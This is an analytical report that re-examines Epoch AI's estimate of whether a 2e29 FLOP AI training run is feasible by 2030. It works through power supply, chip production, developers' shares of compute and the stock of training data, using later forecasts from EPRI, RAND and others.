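The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-commissioned review by a large group of experts, reproduces Epoch AI's chart of the four limits. According to the chart's caption, runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4 are technically feasible despite "many orders of magnitude of uncertainty". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop growth at current rates before 2030 if investment continues. The estimated power needed for the largest run of 2030 rose from 1–5 GW in the 2025 edition to 4–16 GW in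 the 2026 edition.

The higher range comes from a 2025 forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. There, Epoch AI described its 2024 finding more cautiously, saying that fourfold growth through 2030 was "possible" and would require over 5 GW. It added that supplying 4–16 GW for one run might not be feasible, especially at the upper end.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reaches a more confident conclusion than Epoch AI: campuses of 1 to 5 GW would probably be available, so power would not limit growth at the current rate. But in Epoch AI's calculation, a 5 GW campus reaches 2e29 FLOP only if the run lasts more than 300 days, longer than the nine months at the top of its 80% interval for run length. A 100-day run on the same campus would reach about 7e28 FLOP.

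## Estimates from the power supply

Power is the tightest of Epoch AI's four limits, so the case for a 2e29 FLOP run depends heavily on how much electricity the run would draw and how much one developer could get. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis estimates that the run would draw about 6 gigawatts (GW) and that one developer could get about 8 GW. One GW is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

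### How much power the run would draw

The calculation starts with a single chip. An H100 draws up to 700 W. Other processors and network equipment in the cluster nearly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another 20%:

700 W × 1.96 × 1.2 ≈ 1,700 W

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, so the run needed 27 MW. A run of 2e29 FLOP would take about 5,000 times as much compute. With the same chips, precision and 72-day duration, it would draw 135 GW, more than a quarter of the average US electricity output in 2023.

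Epoch AI expected three changes to bring this down. Chips had been doing about 1.28 times as much work per watt each year, which makes them about 4 times as efficient after six years. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the work per watt again. Training runs had also been getting 20% longer each year. If that continued, the 2030 run would last 3 times as long as Llama's, or about 216 days, and would need a third of the power at any moment. Together the three changes reduce the power by a factor of 24:

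27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 GW. The earlier example of 16 million H100s running for six months gives a similar figure. Those chips would draw 27 GW, but successors four times as efficient would need only about 7 GW for the same computation. At that efficiency, each gigawatt supports about 3e28 FLOP in a six-month run.

For comparison, Grand Coulee in Washington, the largest power station in the US, has a capacity of 6.8 GW, and a large aluminium smelter draws about 1 GW.

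The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the run at 2e29 FLOP.

| Assumption changed | Power needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 GW |
| Training stays at 16 bits | 11 GW |
| Utilisation falls from 40% to 21% | 11 GW |
| Runs stay at 72 days | 17 GW |
| Chips get no more efficient | 23 GW |
| Chips improve 1.4× a year instead of 1.28× | 3 GW |
| The run lasts a full year | 3.3 GW |

The projected training run would shrink most if chip efficiency stopped improving, but this is also the least likely failure. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), Epoch AI's forecast with EPRI, revisits these factors and calculates that Nvidia's B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, released two years earlier. That is 27% a year, almost exactly the assumed rate. The most widely used AI chips have improved faster, by about 40% a year.

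The switch to 8 bits is less certain. DeepSeek and Nvidia had both trained models at least partly in 8-bit precision by 2025, but EPRI warns that the full doubling may not appear in practice, because lower precision can make training worse or leave chips less busy. Run length is the least certain of the three. Many recent frontier runs lasted around 100 days, and the longest EPRI lists, for Falcon-180B, lasted 180. A 216-day run would be longer than any of these, and developers are under pressure to release new models every few months.

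### What one campus could supply

A developer can power a campus from a plant next door or from the local grid. In 2024 the best example of a campus powered by a neighboring plant was Amazon's in Pennsylvania, which had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant, 35 times the power needed to train Llama. Two utilities were trying to cap the deal at 300 MW, arguing that it let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs.

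Existing plants have little capacity available for much larger power deals. Epoch AI counted at least 27 US power stations above 2.5 GW, but much of their output is already committed under long-term contracts. It found only two stations above 3 GW built since 2000, and one, in Florida, took five years from permit to completion. Epoch AI concluded that campuses above 3 GW would probably have to draw on the grid.

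Epoch AI treats 10 GW as the most a local grid could supply to a single campus, because that is about as much as all the data centres in Northern Virginia would need by 2030. The region's nearly 300 data centres had about 5 GW of peak capacity in 2024, and the main utility expected 10% annual growth, which would bring them to about 10 GW by 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said there were sites for 1 GW data centres but that finding one for 5 GW would be hard. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing a campus, then called Stargate, that would reach 5 GW by 2030.

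Epoch AI used this evidence to estimate 1 to 5 GW for a single campus. Plans that EPRI had listed by August 2025 support the lower end. They include 1.2 GW in Abilene, Texas (OpenAI), 2.2 GW in Indiana (Amazon and Anthropic) and 2 GW in Louisiana by 2030 (Meta). The upper end is more doubtful because EPRI marks Microsoft's 5 GW plan as possibly cancelled, and Meta's possible expansion to 5 GW has no clear date. A 2 GW campus would support about 6e28 FLOP in six months, less than a third of the compute for the projected run.

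### What the whole country could supply

Epoch AI used four steps to estimate how much power a developer could get by spreading the run over many sites.

It first estimated the capacity of all US data centres. They were using a little over 20 GW on average, and data centres typically use 40–60% of the power they are rated for, so total capacity was about 40 GW. Growth of 15% a year for six years would raise this to about 90 GW. Most of the existing capacity served ordinary computing such as websites and cloud storage. Epoch AI assumed that this part would grow 8% a year, from 37 GW to 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI, ten times what AI had at the end of 2023. Finally, it assumed that one developer could put 26% of all AI capacity into a single run:

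(90 GW − 60 GW) × 26% ≈ 8 GW

The result is very sensitive to the 15% growth rate, because the power left for AI is the difference between two large numbers. Epoch AI considered total growth of 10–30% a year achievable. The table shows the results across that range if other uses still take 60 GW.

| Growth in total capacity per year | Total in 2030 | Left for AI | One run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 GW | 11 GW | 3 GW |
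| 15% | 93 GW | 33 GW | 8 GW |
| 20% | 119 GW | 59 GW | 15 GW |
| 30% | 193 GW | 133 GW | 35 GW |

This growth rate accounts for most of the width of the 80% interval, 2 to 45 GW. The growth of other uses matters less, except when the total grows slowly. Forecasts of the growth in other uses ranged from 8% to 11% a year. At 11%, with the total growing 15%, one run could still get 6 GW. But if the total and other uses both grow 10% a year, only about 5 GW remains for all AI, and one run gets 1.4 GW. Varying the single-run share across Epoch AI's range of 16% to 40% moves the central estimate only between 5 and 12 GW.

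The 15% annual growth rate came from several sources that roughly agreed. The utility Dominion was planning for 10–15% in Virginia, a smaller utility there expected 17%, and Goldman Sachs projected 15% nationally. Actual capacity had grown faster, by about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023. *AI for AI* (2026) reports that US data centres used 76 TWh of electricity in 2018 and more than 200 TWh in 2025, which also works out to growth of about 15% a year. Growth may have slowed towards the end of that period, since EPRI's figure for 2023 was already 176 TWh.

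Newer forecasts are mostly higher. EPRI's 2025 study compared four ways of projecting the power capacity of AI alone, based on installed chips, chip production and two views of capital spending. Assuming that half the world's AI capacity is in the US, the four methods project 30 to 70 GW there in 2030. With the same 26% share, one run could get 8 to 18 GW. However, these methods mostly estimate how much power the chips would need and assume it will be supplied.

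EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) instead starts from data centre projects. Its low scenario includes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, and data centres use 9% of US electricity in 2030. The medium scenario includes all projects under construction, three quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning, which raises the share to 13%. The top of the range is 17%. If total US consumption stayed near its current level, 9% would be about 375 TWh, close to the 400 TWh that Goldman Sachs projected in 2024, so Epoch AI's central case resembles EPRI's low scenario. In the medium scenario, capacity would be about 120 GW, roughly a third more than in Epoch AI's central case. If other uses still took 60 GW, twice as much would remain for AI as in that case, and one run could get about 16 GW.

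### Why later estimates of demand are higher

EPRI's 2025 study reached its forecast of 4–16 GW for the largest run of 2030 by working with growth rates:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

With past rates this gives 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3× a year, close to the 2.2× that EPRI found by measuring training clusters directly. For the years to 2030, the study assumes that compute grows 4.2× a year, efficiency 1.33× to 1.52× (the higher rate includes a switch to 8 bits), and run length only 1.1× to 1.2×. A Monte Carlo simulation combines these into growth of 2.6× a year, with an 80% interval of 2.2× to 2.9×. The starting point is a trend value of about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025:

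80 MW × 2.2⁵ ≈ 4 GW

80 MW × 2.6⁵ ≈ 9.5 GW

80 MW × 2.9⁵ ≈ 16 GW

The middle value is close to the 9 GW that Pilz and colleagues get by extending the growth of supercomputers.

Most of the gap between 9.5 GW and 6 GW comes from the starting point. The 2024 calculation began with Llama's 27 MW in mid-2024 and implied growth of about 2.4× a year, which would have reached only 42 MW by the start of 2025, when EPRI's trend was already at 80 MW. Slower growth in run length explains most of the remainder. Efficiency doesn't explain the gap, because an eightfold gain over six years is about 1.41× a year, near the middle of EPRI's range. Some of the extra power would also provide extra compute, since 9.5 GW for six months supports about 3e29 FLOP.

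Even a starting point of 80 MW may be too low. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used about 150 MW, and applying the same growth rates to that figure gives 8 to 31 GW. But the forecast may overstate growth, because it assumes that developers will build bigger clusters to keep compute on trend once they can't lengthen their runs any further. Epoch AI notes that developers might instead accept slower growth in compute, in which case power demand would grow at closer to the historical 2.2× a year and end up near 4 GW.

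RAND, a policy research institute, made its own projection in early 2025. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reports that if the growth of training compute continued, a single run could need up to 1 GW in one place by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. The difference between 8 GW and 6 GW is small, since starting from Llama's 27 MW, growth of 2.4× a year gives about 6 GW after six years and 2.6× gives about 8 GW. RAND's estimate of demand equals Epoch AI's estimate of supply by coincidence.

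RAND's totals for all AI data centres, 68 GW worldwide in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030, are much further from the other forecasts. According to EPRI, RAND started from 10.7 GW at the beginning of 2025 and used a growth rate of 70% a year, taken from Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of chip production. Five years at that rate would give only about 150 GW. RAND's published totals grow by about 70% a year between 2027 and 2030, but much faster before 2027. Its projections are not fully independent evidence, since they use a central input from Epoch AI.

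### Waiting for the grid

All the supply estimates assume that data centres can connect to the power they need, but connections are slow. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis gave about ten years for a new transmission line, five years for the average new power plant to get through the grid connection queue, and up to two years for delivery of a large transformer. RAND found that grid connection requests took four to seven years in key regions such as Virginia. At those speeds, many connections requested now won't be ready by 2030. Developers can't always pay to shorten the wait, because regulators oversee what utilities charge and may stop data centres from outbidding other customers.

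This objection applies most strongly to the upper part of the 2 to 45 GW range. The central growth rate of 15% is based largely on utilities' own plans, and utilities know their own queues. Growth of 30% a year would require them to build much faster than they planned.

Epoch AI argued that a developer in a hurry could afford to build new power stations. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, not counting permits, and the US added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. In 2024, a gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. For one H100, that means $1,500 to $4,000 for its share of the plant, plus about $2,000 for electricity during a nine-month run, compared with $30,000 for the chip. Chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more energy-efficient, so Epoch AI expected power to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030.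 It still left this construction out of its estimate. Gas plants need pipelines, which NextEra's head considered an obstacle, and the largest cloud companies had promised to become carbon neutral by 2030.

Developers have since done much of what Epoch AI left out. Many now build power plants on their own sites ("behind the meter"), so that the power doesn't pass through the public grid. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) cites the research firm Cleanview, which counts 4.9 GW of such gas plants operating at US data centres, 15.8 GW under construction and more than 115 GW announced. Developers announced the vast majority of these plants after the start of 2025. A company that could use 26% of the capacity now operating or under construction for a single training run would have 5.4 GW, nearly enough for 2e29 FLOP without grid power. No company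 is known to control that much of this capacity, and more than 80% of the announced capacity is still only planned.

A shortage of gas turbines could have stopped this expansion. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, who track data centre construction at the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *US Grid Constraints* (2026) that the shortage proved far easier to overcome than many had feared, because newer suppliers such as Bloom Energy and Wärtsilä provided other kinds of equipment. They agree with the objection that the grid can't add capacity fast enough, and expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028.

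On-site plants also face delays. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* notes that they depend, like the grid, on vulnerable supply chains for electrical equipment. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies. Permits can also be a problem. xAI ran some of its gas turbines in Memphis without them and is still in court over it.

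TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) reports RAND's estimate of how much of the planned US power capacity will be available by 2030. Companies plan to add about 300 GW, half on the grid and half behind the meter. After allowing for failed projects, plant closures and sources that don't always run, RAND expects a net gain of 82 GW, of which 49 GW is behind the meter. That would more than cover the 50 GW of data centre growth between 2024 and 2030 in Epoch AI's central case, though factories, homes and electric cars will also use some of the power. If data centre capacity grew by 20% a year, the extra 80 GW or so would use nearly all of the gain.

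RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that reforms, including faster permits and grid connections, could add 92–297 GW by 2030. The largest reliable part, 65–130 GW, would come from changes to grid connections, such as letting new plants use spare connection capacity at existing sites. The total is the sum of four separate estimates, although RAND says the reforms depend on one another. For instance, faster permits help little if the finished plant has to wait to connect to the grid.

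Power supply also varies widely by region, which national totals don't show. RAND found that most of the planned grid capacity is in Texas, while some other regions could lose more capacity from plant closures than they gain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* mentions abundant gas and lighter regulation among the reasons developers choose Texas. *AI for AI* cites about 100 GW of planned data centres there, more than in the next two states combined. A developer with sites in Virginia can't use spare power in Texas unless it builds there too, so the 8 GW estimate assumes that one company can collect its share of power across several grids and run the sites as one cluster.

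## Estimates from chip production and one developer's share of it

Chips are the next constraint after power in Epoch AI's 2024 model, with a median limit of 9e29 FLOP, more than four times the headline figure. That median combines an estimate of how much AI computing power factories will have produced by 2030 with an estimate of the share one developer can use in a single run. Sales since 2024 have outpaced the production estimate, but developers have used a much smaller share than the model assumes.

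### Packaging, memory and wafers

TSMC prints many copies of a processor, called dies, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. It then joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep them running. TSMC's main process for this packaging step is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that packaging and memory, not the supply of dies, were limiting the output of AI chips.

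New packaging lines need complex equipment from many vendors, but TSMC was adding them quickly. It expected to go from about 14,500 CoWoS wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 a month in December 2024, and announced plans to grow 60% a year through 2026. Recent annual increases had ranged from 30% to 100%.

Memory production was growing at similar rates. HBM volume was on course to double or triple in 2024, though much of the increase came from converting production lines that had made ordinary memory. For the longer term, Nvidia's main memory supplier, SK Hynix, projected that demand would grow 60% a year, and one analyst firm expected output to grow 45% a year.

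Chip companies also forecast rapid growth. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year, and AMD expected 70% for data centre chips. Epoch AI adjusted these figures for rising prices to get volume growth of about 35% and 60%. Its stated method, subtracting five percentage points for TSMC's rising profit margin, would give 45% instead of 35%, but both figures fall within its final range of 30–100% a year.

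The supply of wafers sets an upper limit on chip production. In early 2024 TSMC could make roughly 2.2 million wafers a year with its two most advanced processes, and one wafer yields about 28 H100s. The 2 million H100s expected that year would need about 71,000 wafers, or 5% of the capacity of the process that makes them. Wafer capacity grew by only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. Epoch AI assumed that capacity for the most advanced wafers would grow by 5–20% a year, and that AI chips would take about a fifth of the 10 to 37 million wafers produced by 2030.

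This bound hardly affects the central estimate, but it would matter if chip output kept doubling every year. Two million chips in 2024 would become 128 million in 2030, which would need 4.6 million wafers in that year. At the assumed growth rates, TSMC's entire advanced capacity would be between 2.9 and 6.6 million wafers.

### From chips to a training run

The model also assumes that new chips get 44% faster each year. The computing power that factories add each year then grows by a factor of between 1.9 and 2.9:

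1.3 × 1.44 ≈ 1.9

2.0 × 1.44 ≈ 2.9

A simplified version of the calculation starts with 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024, the middle of Epoch AI's range, and adds 2 million H100s that year. The number of chips made then grows 61% a year, halfway between 30% and 100% on a logarithmic scale.

| Year | Chips made (millions) | Speed of each chip (H100 = 1) | H100-equivalents added (millions) | Total at year end (millions) |
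|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2026 | 5 | 2.1 | 11 | 20 |
| 2028 | 14 | 4.3 | 58 | 100 |
| 2029 | 22 | 6.2 | 135 | 240 |
| 2030 | 35 | 8.9 | 310 | 550 |

The total passes 385 million around the middle of 2030. One developer's 26% share of that is 100 million H100-equivalents, which is Epoch AI's median for a single run. With 40% utilisation and a run of about 130 days, near the middle of the assumed two to nine months, the hardware formula gives the published result:

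100,000,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 11,200,000 ≈ 9e29 FLOP

The 80% interval is 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, a 20-fold range. The interval for training compute is 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP, a 50-fold range, which is wider because the length of the run also varies.

Epoch AI's analysis uses the figure of 100 million H100-equivalents in two ways. In the median projection, it is the number that one developer can use. It is also close to what the total world supply would have to be for a run of 2e29 FLOP, because the run takes almost 20 million and one developer might get at most a fifth of the total. The median projection of world supply is nearly four times that requirement.

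One step in the projection may count the same improvement twice. The growth range of 30–100% is for dies of a fixed size, while the 44% appears to be for whole chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two dies in one package, and Epoch AI counts the common GB200 version as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Each die is therefore about 1.25 times as fast as an H100, a gain of about 12% a year over a two-year generation. If later chips also get faster mainly by adding dies, the projection overstates growth.

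The upper case of 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP assumes that packaging and memory no longer limit production and that all of TSMC's most advanced wafers go to AI chips. AI companies would have to outbid phone makers for those wafers, which the high margins on AI chips could allow. A single buyer has taken most of the supply before, as Apple took around 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2023. Epoch AI calls this scenario plausible but leaves it out of its main estimate.

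### What factories have delivered

The 2024 analysis cited forecasts of 1.5 to 2 million H100s for that year. Epoch AI's later data put sales of the H100 and the similar H200 at 2.7 million. Cumulative sales of all AI chips reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), compared with only 9 million in the simplified projection above. Part of the difference arises because the projection starts with only H100s in 2024 and omits that year's chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

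Growth has also been within the projected range of 1.9× to 2.9× a year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. This measurement counts computing power directly, so it avoids the problem of dies and chips.

Sales had grown much faster in 2023, at roughly 6× a year, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and ChatGPT set off a rush to buy it. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of the quarter that closed in July 2026. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more units in the third quarter of 2026 than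 in the second, with twice the total computing power.

These totals can be used to estimate when cumulative sales will pass 100 million H100-equivalents. About 4 million of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 came in the last quarter. If quarterly sales grow 2.5× a year from that level, the total reaches 31 million in mid-2026. Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year, and applying that rate to the 12 million sold by mid-2025 also gives 31 million. The table continues from mid-2026 at different growth rates.

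| Annual growth in sales after mid-2026 | Total passes 100 million | Total at the end of 2029 | 26% of that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Early 2029 | 120 million | 31 million |
| 1.9× | End of 2027 | 390 million | 100 million |
| 2.5× | October 2027 | 760 million | 200 million |
| 2.9× | September 2027 | 1.1 billion | 290 million |

At the slowest growth rate in the 2024 range, the world would still have 390 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, about what the median projection implied for mid-2030. If sales stopped growing, a developer with 26% of the total would have 31 million, nearly twice the 16 million needed for a six-month run of 2e29 FLOP.

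The 2027 date is fairly robust to errors in the data. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual chips mostly extend about 1.5× either way, and an error of that size in the whole series would move the date by only about five months. The data count chips when they are delivered, before they are installed. If installation takes one or two quarters, the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents in operation in the first half of 2028. The totals also include chips that owners have since retired, which matters little while sales grow quickly but would matter more in the first row of the table.

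Limits on funding could slow this growth before limits on manufacturing do. Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so manufacturers have had a strong incentive to expand. But spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI notes that it already takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Their spending has grown about 70% a year, but this may not continue after 2026.

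### Where the 26% comes from

To estimate the share one developer could use, Epoch AI looked for the company with the most AI chips at the start of 2024. This was probably Google, with 0.4 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million. The middles of these ranges give a share of about 33%. Google publishes little about its chips, so the estimate relies on TechInsights, an analyst firm that inferred TPU shipments partly from Broadcom's revenue.

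Epoch AI then assumed that the company would use 80% of its chips for training:

33% × 80% ≈ 26%

The published range of 16–40% comes from varying Google's share between 20% and 50%. The fraction of a company's chips used for training is fixed at 80%, so the range doesn't account for uncertainty about how a company divides its chips between training and other work.

The argument for 80% begins with a theoretical result that developers should spend similar amounts of compute on training models and on running them for users. Most of the running comes after the training. Suppose a developer uses one unit of compute to train its 2029 model and another unit to serve that model in 2030. If training compute grows fourfold, the 2030 model needs four units, so training takes four of the five units in use that year, or 80%. (Epoch AI's own wording divides the total into one quarter and three quarters,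 which would give 75% and a final share of 25%.)

The result depends on how fast training compute grows. If it grows by a factor of g each year, training takes g ÷ (g + 1) of the total, which falls to 67% when g is 2. More importantly, the argument treats all training compute as a single run and leaves nothing for experiments. Epoch AI defends the high share by noting that a company can use a new cluster first for one large run and later for serving customers. That is physically possible, but the company would have to postpone most of its other work for months.

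### What developers have used since

Google still owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the assumed 33% was a reasonable estimate of its ownership. But its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had far less to use. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include other AI developers, and it uses some of the rest for products such as recommendation systems.

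Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The last column compares these amounts with 16 million H100-equivalents, the world total in operation if chips take one quarter to install.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Share of world total |
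|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2) | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million (1.0–2.5) | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7) | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million (0.6–1.6) | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million (0.6–0.7) | 4% |

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share at 10–15%. The share is higher if chips take longer to install, because fewer would then be in operation worldwide. OpenAI's figure is the most reliable of the larger ones, because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. An estimate based on its cloud spending gives almost the same result. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain, because outsiders have to guess how the parent companies divide their chips.

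Some developers couldn't easily put even this much into one run. In its 2024 calculation, Epoch AI left out Google's Nvidia chips because Google had always trained its flagship models on TPUs alone. Anthropic has a mixture of Nvidia chips, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's fleet by power, so if a run has to use one type of chip, Anthropic could have committed only about half its computing power.

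The 80% for training also looks high. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Customer demand may push the research share down further. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. If Google kept its 33% but used only half of it for training, the single-run share would be about 16%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

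Not all research compute goes to training released models, either. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The research spending figures for these two companies come from stock market filings, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute, chip utilisation and rental prices.

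These percentages measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the actual operations is probably higher. The percentages also cover a whole year, while a run lasts only part of it. If OpenAI spent 10% of a year's research compute on a single run lasting 130 days, that run would occupy about 28% of its research compute while it was under way. With half of the company's compute going to research and a 12% share of the world's compute, the run would occupy:

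12% × 50% × 28% ≈ 1.7%

This rough figure combines data from 2024 and 2025, but it is close to the 2.5% that Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gave for a frontier run in 2025.

### The chip limit with a smaller share

The next table shows the largest run for three shares: Epoch AI's 26%, the 10% that a leading developer used for all its work in 2025, and the 2% that a single run seems to have used. Each run lasts 130 days at 40% utilisation. The columns use three world totals: the total at the end of 2029 if sales do not grow after mid-2026, the median of the 2024 projection, and the total at the end of 2029 if sales grow 2.5× a year.

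| Single-run share | 120 million (no growth) | 385 million (2024 median) | 760 million (2.5× growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.8e29 FLOP | 9e29 FLOP | 1.8e30 FLOP |
| 10% | 1.1e29 FLOP | 3.5e29 FLOP | 7e29 FLOP |
| 2% | 2e28 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP | 1.4e29 FLOP |

A run of 2e29 FLOP would need 22 million H100-equivalents for 130 days, or about 6% of the world's chips under the 2024 median projection. A developer with 10% of the world's chips could do it, but would have to use more than half of them. A developer with 2% could not reach 2e29 FLOP in any column of the table.

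Whether the low shares weaken the projection depends on their cause. OpenAI chose to use most of its research compute for experiments. It could have paused them to train a larger model, but it would have lost the results it uses to decide which model is worth training. Compute used to serve customers is harder to divert to training, because the revenue helps pay for the chips.

A developer's share of the world's chips is closer to a real limit, because the developer would have to outbid other companies to increase it. But this limit can change quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI, adding about 300,000 H100-equivalents without waiting for new chips.

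The 2% share therefore suits a forecast of what developers will do, but an estimate of the largest feasible run should use a share closer to 10%. This weakens Epoch AI's chip estimate but does not refute it. Dividing the published interval by 2.6 lowers the rough probability that chips would allow 2e29 FLOP from about 80% to a little under 60%. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the world total will be about twice the 2024 median, which raises the probability back to nearly 75%.

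The leading developers' shares are also rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If both rates continued for four more years, OpenAI's share would rise from 11% to about 35%, roughly the share that Epoch AI assumed for Google. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, both faster than the computing power of new chips was growing.

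Developers can't gain share indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute and their compute grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year from around $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

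## Estimates from the stock of training data

A developer with enough chips and electricity still needs data to train on, and data is the most uncertain of Epoch AI's four limits. Under the Chinchilla rule, compute grows with the square of the data, so 30 times as many tokens support 900 times as much compute:

training compute = 0.3 × tokens²

Because of the square, an estimate of the data stock that is three times too high makes the compute limit nine times too high.

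### Text alone

In 2024 the largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, a little over 30 times as much:

0.3 × (500 trillion)² ≈ 8e28 FLOP

A training run of 2e29 FLOP would use a model with 25 trillion parameters and need about 820 trillion tokens, well over the stock of text available in 2024.

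The 500 trillion figure comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), which they later updated with 2024 data. They estimated that Google's index has 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens, and the median of their simulation is 510 trillion. The page count is the least certain input, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The interval for the whole stock is 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens, which corresponds to 5e27 to 1.3e30 FLOP.

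Much of this text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues believe developers can use 10–40% of deduplicated web text without making the model much worse. Developers can also train on the same text several times. For its median estimate, Epoch AI assumes that filtering leaves a fifth of the stock and that five passes over the remainder offset the loss. The 500 trillion tokens are therefore 100 trillion tokens of filtered text, each used five times.

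Epoch AI also expects the amount of text on the web to grow by about 7% a year, which would bring the stock to 750 trillion tokens by 2030 and the limit to 1.7e29 FLOP. It left this growth out of the worked example but included it in the final interval. On these assumptions, text alone would nearly be enough for the projected run.

Copyright could reduce the supply, although Epoch AI doubted that it would do so by much. Individual authors would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work, and large publishers were already selling licences. The loss could be greater for books and newspapers, which are among the best sources.

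### Images, video and audio

Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It based the video figure on YouTube, which has around 14 billion videos averaging about ten minutes each. For the image figure, it assumed that people take roughly a trillion pictures a year.

To add these to the text, Epoch AI needed a conversion rate. Its central guess is 22 tokens per image or second of video. One encoder stores a small image as 32 tokens from a dictionary of 2,048 entries, so each token carries 11 bits. A text token typically comes from a dictionary of 65,536 entries and carries 16 bits:

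32 × 11 ÷ 16 = 22 text tokens

Estimates of how many text tokens an image is equivalent to range from 2 to 290. The low end comes from a study that found a tiny image adds about as much information to its caption as two or three words. The high end comes from an encoder that uses 256 tokens per image from a larger dictionary, equivalent to about 290 text tokens. Some models use more tokens per image, such as Chameleon-34B with 1,024, but Epoch AI expects encoders to become more efficient.

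The table adds 20 trillion images and seconds of video to 500 trillion tokens of text. The last column is based on an assumed 50% growth in the whole stock by 2030.

| Tokens per image or second | Total tokens, 2024 | Largest run, 2024 stock | Largest run, 2030 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 500 trillion | 8e28 FLOP | 1.7e29 FLOP |
| 2 | 540 trillion | 9e28 FLOP | 2e29 FLOP |
| 22 | 940 trillion | 2.7e29 FLOP | 6e29 FLOP |
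| 100 | 2,500 trillion | 1.9e30 FLOP | 4e30 FLOP |
| 290 | 6,300 trillion | 1.2e31 FLOP | 2.7e31 FLOP |

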